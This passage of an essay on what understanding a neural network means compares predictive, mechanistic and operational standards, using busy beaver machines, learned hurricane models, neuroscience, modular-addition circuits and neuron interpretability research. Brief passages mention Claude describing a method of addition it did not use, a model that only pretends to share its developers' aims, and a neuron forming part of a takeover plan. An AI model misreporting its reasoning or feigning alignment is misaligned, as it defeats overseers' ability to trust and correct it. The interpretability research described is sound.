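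Someone who equates understanding with prediction has to specify a level of description before seeing which forecasts succeed, because nearly every system is predictable at some level. Anyone can predict that the rods of a double pendulum will stay attached to each other, but this is hardly evidence of understanding.

With Antihydra the reply runs into trouble, though at first it seems to succeed. Suppose that even and odd numbers turn up like heads and tails. Let *p* be the probability that the counter ever drops to one below its present value. Half the time the next number is odd and the counter drops at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so

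*p* = ½ + ½*p*³.

The relevant solution is *p* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Once the counter is at 11, it must fall by 12 for the machine to halt, which has a probability of *p*¹², or about 1 in 322. The chance of halting then shrinks rapidly, because the counter rises by half a point per round on average. The same arithmetic applies to Hydra, and after four million rounds bbchallenge puts its chance of halting at about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹⁹⁰⁹⁹. Researchers describe both machines as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

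Few forecasts are made with as much confidence as this one. But it treats a deterministic sequence as a series of coin tosses, and nobody has proved that the sequence is balanced enough for the conclusion to hold. Researchers are practically certain that Antihydra runs for ever, but they can't say why it must. A predictivist has to count this forecast as nearly perfect understanding of whether the machine halts, while the people who work on the problem regard that question as unsolved.

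Another machine on the same list is hard to predict even statistically. bbchallenge estimates that it has a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a pattern that repeats forever as it moves along the tape. If this estimate is right, a forecast based on it has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Nobody understands the machine well enough to say whether it will halt, but researchers do know how it works at the level of its rules, which fit on one line.

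Neural networks might be computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense. If so, nobody could work out a language model's exact replies from its weights much faster than by running it. It could still be possible to predict which tasks the model can do or what kinds of mistakes it makes, just as chaos in the weather doesn't rule out predicting the climate.

### Forecasting hurricanes without the equations

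Weather forecasting is an example of the reverse. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the physics of moving air, heat and water to compute what happens in each cell. A learned model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past data, without being given the equations.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Nature that August, describes a learned model that forecasts hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. The researchers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. During the 2025 season, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast that Hurricane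 Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

In a separate test, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three learned models, including DeepMind's FGN, with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. FGN predicted location better for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. The learned models still had weaknesses in predicting storm strength and in the spread of their forecasts. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, likewise note that learned models persistently underestimate storm strength, and they train a second model to correct the first.

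Google DeepMind's researchers cannot fully explain why their model predicts a storm's strength so well. The model uses grid cells 28 kilometres across, and a smaller version does well with cells of 111 kilometres. Forecasters had thought that predicting strength required a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it take place close to the storm's core. Google DeepMind reports that the result surprised scientists and calls the reason an open research question.

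A forecaster who uses such a model can predict where a hurricane will go. This doesn't break the rule against running the system on the case in question, because she is running a weather model, not the hurricane itself. By the predictive standard, she understands hurricanes better than her predecessors did. Most people would hesitate to say so, for much the same reason that de Regt and Dieks denied that a perfect oracle would count as a theory.

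Chirimuuta develops this objection through two cases from neuroscience. To let a paralysed person move a robotic arm, engineers need a program that infers the intended movement from the firing of brain cells. In an early method, they assumed that each cell fires most strongly for one direction of movement, and added up these directions in proportion to the firing. A person can make this kind of prediction without a computer: if a cell for "down" fires strongly and one for "left" fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. Later, recurrent neural networks let users move a cursor to its targets faster than the best conventional method did, but the engineers could no longer describe in words how firing related to movement.

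Research on vision followed the same pattern. Simple models predicted how visual cells respond to dots and bars of light but failed on photographs and films. Neural networks predicted responses to natural scenes much better. Even a network trained only on responses to flickering noise predicted them fairly well.

Chirimuuta points out that on Hempel's view these networks ought to have solved the problem, because they contain accurate functions from what the eye receives to what the cell does. She answers that such explanations give "what is to be expected, but not why". A scientist can't use them to say why the cell computes this function and not another. She also doubts that better tools for examining networks would remove the trade-off. Even if the whole function were written out, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do.

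The models that Chirimuuta thinks provide more understanding are false, which is awkward for her position. For example, the early method relied on the false assumption that cells in the motor cortex represent all directions equally. She accepts this and holds that understanding often depends on simplifications that are false but close enough for the purpose. A predictivist may fairly ask how far from the truth a model can be before it only makes people feel that they understand.

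The contrast is also less sharp for weather than for brain cells. A physics-based simulation of a hurricane involves more calculations than anyone can follow. Meteorologists understand hurricanes largely through simpler theory, such as how warm seawater supplies energy. Switching to a learned model improves their forecasts but leaves their understanding of why storms form about the same.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart argues that a learned weather model's forecasts alone don't improve our understanding of the weather. To understand why a storm happened, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and she has to accept it, have grounds for accepting it and be able to reason with it. The model's weights might contain such an explanation, but its users typically don't know whether it is there, so they can't accept it or reason with it. Beisbart allows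 that scientists can still learn about causes by using such a model as a tool in a longer investigation.

### What would happen if things were different

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward connected prediction and mechanism in a single account of explanation. He argued that an explanation should enable people to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. On his account, one thing explains another only if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change to the first that does not affect the second by any other route.

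This account rules out the barometer as an explanation of the storm, because moving the needle by hand makes no difference to the storm. It also shows what was right about Scriven's example. A doctor can know that the patient would not have developed paresis if he had never had syphilis, even though she would have forecast that he would stay well. Likewise, a physicist can say what would change in a double pendulum if the rods were longer or the release lower.

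Answering a what-if question means predicting what would happen in a case that someone has altered. A person can sometimes predict unaltered cases very well from correlations alone, as the sailor with the barometer does. But to predict altered cases, she needs to know what depends on what, which is the kind of knowledge the mechanistic standard requires.

A model can predict accurately without recovering the mechanism behind what it predicts. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational forces behind the motion, the forces made no sense, and the law of gravity they implied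 changed with the part of the data examined. The article argues that such a model could predict where points of light will appear in the sky but could not send a rocket to the moon. Firing a rocket's engines is an intervention, and the orbit data include no interventions.

Learned weather models may do better. Chalumeau and colleagues checked the relationship between wind and air pressure in the predicted storms, which characterises a storm's structure. They concluded that the models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather. This is some evidence that a forecaster could get sensible answers by altering the starting conditions and rerunning the model, although extreme storms that occurred are a milder test than conditions nobody has observed.

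Even then, it is unclear whether getting answers this way is enough. Chirimuuta notes that a network trained on the responses of visual cells can predict how a cell would respond to a picture that was never shown, so on a loose reading of Woodward it explains the cell's behaviour. On a stricter reading, an explanation has to make clear how the response depends on the picture, and the network fails to do this. She leaves open which reading is correct. The stricter one fits the forecaster's case better. If the forecaster has to run the model again for every what-if question, she has a very useful oracle, but she can't yet tell from one answer what the next will be.

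The same test applies to neural networks. A researcher can test what a language model would have answered if the prompt had been different or if some of its internal parts had been switched off. If she correctly predicts which answers will change when she switches off a particular part, her prediction depends on knowing what that part does.

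## The mechanistic standard: finding the algorithm a network runs

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network has to identify the parts, what each part does, and how the parts combine to produce the behaviour. It also needs evidence from interventions that the account is right. A mechanic can explain a car's brakes in the same way. The pedal puts fluid under pressure, the fluid pushes the pads, and the pads rub against discs that turn with the wheels, which slows the car. If someone doubts her, she can drain the fluid and show that the pedal no longer works.

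*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the program that picks a token from the network's probabilities. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist in the network, such as particular activations. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces the causes step by step from input to output. And it must be falsifiable, meaning a test could show it to be wrong.

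Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the steps the network takes between input and output. Suppose one person thinks a calculator multiplies 12 by 13 by adding up thirteen 12s, while another thinks it works out 12 × 10 and 12 × 3 and adds the results. Both methods give 156, so checking the answer can't show which one the calculator uses. Someone has to look inside the calculator to see whether it adds 120 and 36 or keeps adding 12.

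A list of a network's weights meets many of these conditions, because the weights are real and cause the output. But the list doesn't show what the weights are for, just as a list of pixel values doesn't show what a picture depicts, even though both lists contain that information. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small network's weights that the network had learned to play the video game Pong. But the networks in this work were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and a person who has only the weights still lacks the explanation.

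### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a full mechanistic explanation with very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 becomes 150 − 113 = 37, just as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock on a 12-hour clock.

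Their main network had one block with 512 neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a single number. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the others. It soon memorised the training examples but got most other sums wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

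The network doesn't add in the way children learn at school. It places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. The number *n* sits at the angle *wn*, where *w* is *k* × 360°/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

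sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c*, from 0 to 112, a score based on a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The cosine of zero is 1, and no cosine is larger. The right answer therefore gets the highest possible score.

For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, the angle of 100 is 140.2° and the angle of 50 is 70.1°, after complete turns are removed. The first identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.864. This is the cosine of 210.3°, the angle of 37 on the same circle.

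One circle isn't enough in practice, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. The table shows the scores for four possible answers to 100 + 50, if all five frequencies count equally. (In the real network some count for more than others.)

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
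|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, 45 is almost at the same point as 37, but on the second it is nearly opposite. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie at 2.59, far below the correct answer's score of 5.

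Nanda and colleagues had several reasons to think that the network works like this. They broke its embeddings, the vectors it assigns to the input numbers, into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had much strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The most convincing evidence came from ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. They measured the effect by the network's loss, its average surprise at the right answer, in units of about 1.44 bits.

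| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten signals that carry the five frequencies from the neurons to the output | 5.27 |

Without the ten signals, the network did worse than random guessing among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing what should be irrelevant under the explanation slightly improved the network's performance. The explanation is not quite complete, because 79 neurons didn't fit the formulas well enough to be replaced by them, but few explanations of any network have passed tests this strict.

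Knowing the algorithm helped to explain grokking, but not to predict the intact network's answers, which anyone who can add can already work out. The researchers went back through the training run and measured how well the network would have done with the five frequencies alone. The algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test results stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers had picked out the five frequencies by studying the finished network, and they say they can't predict when such a jump will happen.

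*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a lead that training then enlarges.

### One task, several algorithms

Other networks built much like Nanda's learned the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the step that controls how much information each position in the text takes from the others, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value. Both learned to put numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention then added the angles, as Nanda's network did, using what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm.

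The Clock requires the network to multiply signals from its two inputs, which is hard without adjustable attention. The other network took the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the straight line from 2 to 8. The pairs 12 and 4, and 6 and 10, also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line. Each sum has its own line, so a network can work out the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the lines cut the face into slices.

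The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face, as it is for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums, but a network that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish them. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite, while a Clock network's confidence shouldn't depend on how far apart they are.

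Zhong and colleagues found that with only one circle left in place, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because the circles fail at different distances. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and the distance between the inputs made no difference to its accuracy. Both networks had learned the same task, but people who know which algorithm a network uses can predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged.

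The Clock formula accounted for 75% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, and the Pizza formula for 99%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good fit.

The argument over networks that learn group operations has lasted longer. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, like the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the account of modular addition to such tasks. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and proposed instead that neurons sort the rearrangements into families called cosets, such as all those that move the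 first card to third place, and combine this information to narrow down the answer. Both teams had evidence from inside their networks.

In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third explanation and compared it with the other two using short proofs, like those about the small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. A good explanation should let researchers guarantee a network's accuracy with less calculation than running it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, but only for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Those explanations may still be partly right, since a true but incomplete explanation could fail in the same way.

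Even the number of different algorithms is open to dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single procedure. The procedure is similar to identifying a number by its remainders: if a number below 105 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, it must be 23. Each frequency gives an approximate clue to the answer, and together the clues leave only one possibility. Networks that share this procedure can still compute each clue differently, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on the level of description.

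### Switching off transistors

Ablation worked well for modular addition because Nanda and colleagues already had a hypothesis about what each removal should do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show what can happen without one. They applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in several early home computers. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against that knowledge.

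Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors while it ran one of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour, like those neuroscientists study in animals. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study lesions in a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others, and disabling some of these stopped only one game.

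No transistor in the chip is specifically for Donkey Kong. Each one contributes to a basic operation, such as adding two binary digits or storing one, and a game fails when it depends on an operation that no longer works. A different game might have needed the same transistor. A neuroscientist who found a brain cell that Donkey Kong depended on in this way might say that the cell was for that game.

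The other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of a spot on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in producing it. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those neuroscientists record from brains. These patterns were real, but they didn't reveal the hierarchy engineers use to understand the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory, and these carry out instructions.

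Jonas and Kording had complete data and could do almost any experiment, as researchers can with a neural network, but their methods lacked a good way to identify the right parts from the data. A game is also a very coarse behaviour to test. Lesions might have revealed more if the experimenters had watched the result of each instruction, though they would have needed to know about instructions first.

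### Tracing computations in Claude

Researchers who study a language model have the same problem of choosing its parts. Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as natural units for human understanding because many appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Researchers began to train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. They hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

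*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) was the largest early attempt to trace computations with such features. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of Austin. This suggested that the model had not just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. When the researchers then replaced the Texas features in the model itself with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The experiment tested what would happen if the features were different, which is the kind of question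 Woodward thought an explanation should answer.

They also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. So people can't find out which algorithm a model uses just by asking it.

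Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation. The substitute model never matched the original perfectly, so each graph includes a remainder for whatever the features miss. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

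According to Astral Codex Ten, confidence in features had begun to fall by 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model produced different lists of features, and features with clear names turned out to be vague. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any text that was faintly religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

### What single neurons do

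In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped produce the evidence against neurons that he now rejects.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have. He says he had looked at the images hundreds of times without asking what they might have in common. He also blames the network's design for the many neurons in its last layer that seemed to make no sense. After he trained it with more modern components, on the same data and at the same size, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

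Cammarata thinks most neurons in language models also have one main job, and that their other, seemingly unrelated jobs usually grew out of it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. The researchers don't yet understand the other 2–4%.

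In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Cammarata agrees that the exact percentage depends on how many weak activations someone counts and on what counts as one thing. The definition of "one thing" matters a good deal, because a researcher who is free to choose the concept afterwards can often find something that cats and cars have in common.

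Other results depend less on finding a clever description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to describe a computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

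In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to sailing can easily tell a passage about yachts from one about tax law, but might struggle to tell it from one about canoes. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The test covered only strong activations, although these appear to matter most. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose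 by only 2.9%.

Several specialists think all this falls far short of understanding a model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC, the nonprofit that proposed counting surprise in bits, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

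Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because they measure different things. A person might have a correct label for every variable in a chess program, such as "rooks left" or "king in danger", and still not know how the program picks a move. By the mechanistic standard, labels describe the parts and some of what each one does, but not how they combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Cammarata expects the combinations to get easier to work out as the work proceeds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but calls the suggestion highly speculative.

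### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers usually test a mechanistic explanation by changing the network and observing what happens. Users care more about what an unchanged network will do with an untried input. In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire results by recalling that early researchers in the field hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it in use.

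*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li et al., 2025) tested this kind of prediction on hundreds of small transformers. Each had to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and two rules gave the right answer on all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one.

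| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid |
| (() | Invalid | Invalid |
|)( | Valid | Invalid |

The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, like the first two, so a network could score 100% with either rule. Its score couldn't be used to predict what it would do with the third string. The researchers tried to predict this by looking inside the networks while they processed familiar strings. In some networks, the pattern of attention followed the nested structure of the brackets, and those networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Attention patterns on familiar strings therefore helped predict how a network would handle unseen ones.

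But the pattern didn't always explain the behaviour it predicted. In one version of the experiment, Li and colleagues switched off the parts that produced it, and the networks still treated the new strings as before, so the pattern wasn't causing their behaviour. Perhaps something in training produced both the pattern and the preference for nesting. Looking inside a network can therefore improve predictions without revealing the mechanism.

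Forecasting how a language model will respond to any possible prompt is far harder than forecasting the behavior of the networks in this experiment, which were tiny and had two obvious rules to choose between. Still, the method can settle disagreements between explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation system that may choose gendered words based on a person's profession or on a more direct representation of gender. Other researchers could reproduce the evidence for either explanation, but the two make different predictions about unfamiliar sentences. The paper argues that only testing those predictions can show which explanation is a sound basis for changing the system.

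### Full reverse-engineering or partial insight

Nanda led the work on modular addition, the field's best example of a nearly complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now start from a practical problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress by performance on a task. One reason is that without a test that could prove them wrong, researchers can easily convince themselves that they have understood something.

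Another reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which they had compared with linear probes for detecting requests with harmful intent. Linear probes are very simple. A researcher collects activations from examples of two kinds and finds the direction that best separates them. The probes did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of requests. A probe doesn't show the steps in the model's computation, so the method closer to the mechanistic standard was less useful on this task. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that single neurons, on the similar task of detecting harmful text, generally do better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

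Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, or can use a debugger to stop the program and inspect everything. Gao thinks current methods are like printing values, and full understanding would be like using the debugger. It would matter most when two hypotheses about a model predict the same visible behaviour, such as that the model shares its developers' aims or that it only pretends to. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than tools tuned to present ones. As evidence of progress, he cites OpenAI's work on networks with most weights forced to zero, which produced the small circuit for matching quotation marks.

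Gao is right that partial methods can't rule much out. As Nanda himself points out in Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might also form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Researchers would not discover this by studying the neuron on ordinary images, even if they labelled it accurately. But a full account would have to cover all such combinations, and ARC's researchers have not managed one even for a network with 432 weights. Gao's case depends on methods improving enormously, perhaps with AI systems doing most of the work. Nanda's team already has useful results, but a tool that works without anyone knowing why may stop working on the next model without warning.

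## The operational standard: building, steering and repairing a system

Almost everyone would agree that the engineers who built steam locomotives understood them, and people sometimes cite the locomotive in online discussions of AI as an example of real understanding. The engineers could make every part, explain what it did, replace it with a different part that did the same job, and find out why an engine had lost power. AI developers can make a language model more useful, and they know what to try when it misbehaves, but they can't take it apart and say what each piece does.

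The locomotive engineers could reliably build, steer, diagnose and repair their engines, as the operational standard requires. With other systems, people often have only some of these four abilities, so it helps to consider each separately.

| Ability | With a locomotive | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Making it by a recipe | Follow someone else's instructions for assembling an engine | Run the training code on the training data |
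| Re-creating its function by another route | Design a new engine that pulls the same train | Write a program by hand that does what the model does |
| Changing its behaviour as intended | Make it climb steeper hills without using more coal on the flat | Stop it flattering users without making it rude |
| Diagnosing and repairing a fault | Trace a loss of power to a leaking valve and replace the valve | Trace a wrong answer to its cause and remove the cause |

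The comparison slightly overstates what the locomotive engineers understood. In 1824, when steam locomotives had already existed for 20 years, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get out of heat. The early builders understood pistons and valves, and they could repair an engine without knowing what ultimately limits its efficiency.

### Making something by a recipe

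About 9,000 years ago, farmers in Mexico began to turn a wild grass called teosinte into maize. They kept seed from the plants they liked best, sowed it, and did the same the next year. Gregor Mendel did not publish his experiments on heredity until 1866. For nearly all of maize's history, the people who made it did not know how a seed grows into a plant.

Training a neural network is a recipe in much the same sense. The developers choose the ingredients and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure does the rest. Engineers often have to investigate their own inventions. Surfing Complexity's *LLMs are weird, man* gives the example of transistors, whose properties researchers had to measure after making them. Yet the blogger, who could say exactly how a computer stores the number two, had no idea how Claude represents it.

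Success with a recipe is weak evidence of understanding. An experienced breeder knows which crosses tend to produce sturdy stalks, and an AI developer knows which kinds of training data tend to improve a model's arithmetic. Someone who can say what would happen if the recipe were different understands more than someone who can only repeat it, but what both know is how the product is made. A breeder who can reliably produce sweeter maize may still be unable to say why the plants in one corner of the field are wilting.

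Recipes can also let people steer a system without knowing how it works inside, as a rider can steer a horse without knowing anatomy. Surfing Complexity calls it astonishing that Anthropic adjusts Claude's behaviour partly by giving it instructions in English. These instructions work well enough for everyday use.

### Writing the weights by hand

Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on his blackboard when he died in 1988, along with the advice to know how to solve every problem that has been solved. The advice suggests that by "create" he meant working something out for oneself rather than following a recipe.

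A team at OpenAI passed a demanding test of this kind for a small part of a neural network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines ten neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves that face in a particular direction. The team worked out how the network builds these curve detectors over several layers. The earliest neurons involved respond to small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. A line detector excites a curve detector when the line runs along the curve.

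One of the researchers then wrote the weights for a curve-detecting network by hand, without looking up the values in the original. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the small Python program he used to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The hand-written curve detectors responded much like the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and directions, but handled colours and textures less well.

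This part of InceptionV1 contains around 50,000 weights, too many for anyone to choose one by one. But the same pattern of weights recurs in rotated copies, so a person who understands one curve detector needs to learn very little more to understand the other nine. This kind of repetition cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

Writing the weights is a stricter test of an explanation than removing parts and watching what fails. The programmer has to decide what every weight is for, and anything he has overlooked will show up as a difference in behaviour, as it did with colours and textures.

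These results are now old, and even at the time they covered only a small part of one network. Olah reported in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but he still held that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

Nobody appears to have done anything comparable for a substantial part of a large language model. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short hand-written programs, such as ones that count or sort tokens, into transformer weights. But Tracr builds new networks from algorithms people already knew, whereas the curve study re-created something a network had learned in training.

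Two results described earlier come closer. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their modular addition network with formulas, and Goodfire's researchers simulated a language model's neurons from written descriptions. But the formulas cover only one tiny network, and researchers can learn from the descriptions when a neuron fires but not how the weights make it fire. These results would do little to satisfy Nate Soares, who asks for algorithms that people can build by hand.

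### How biologists would fix a radio

A person can know a lot about a system's parts and still be unable to repair it. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined how his fellow biologists would try to fix a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of kinds of molecule in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

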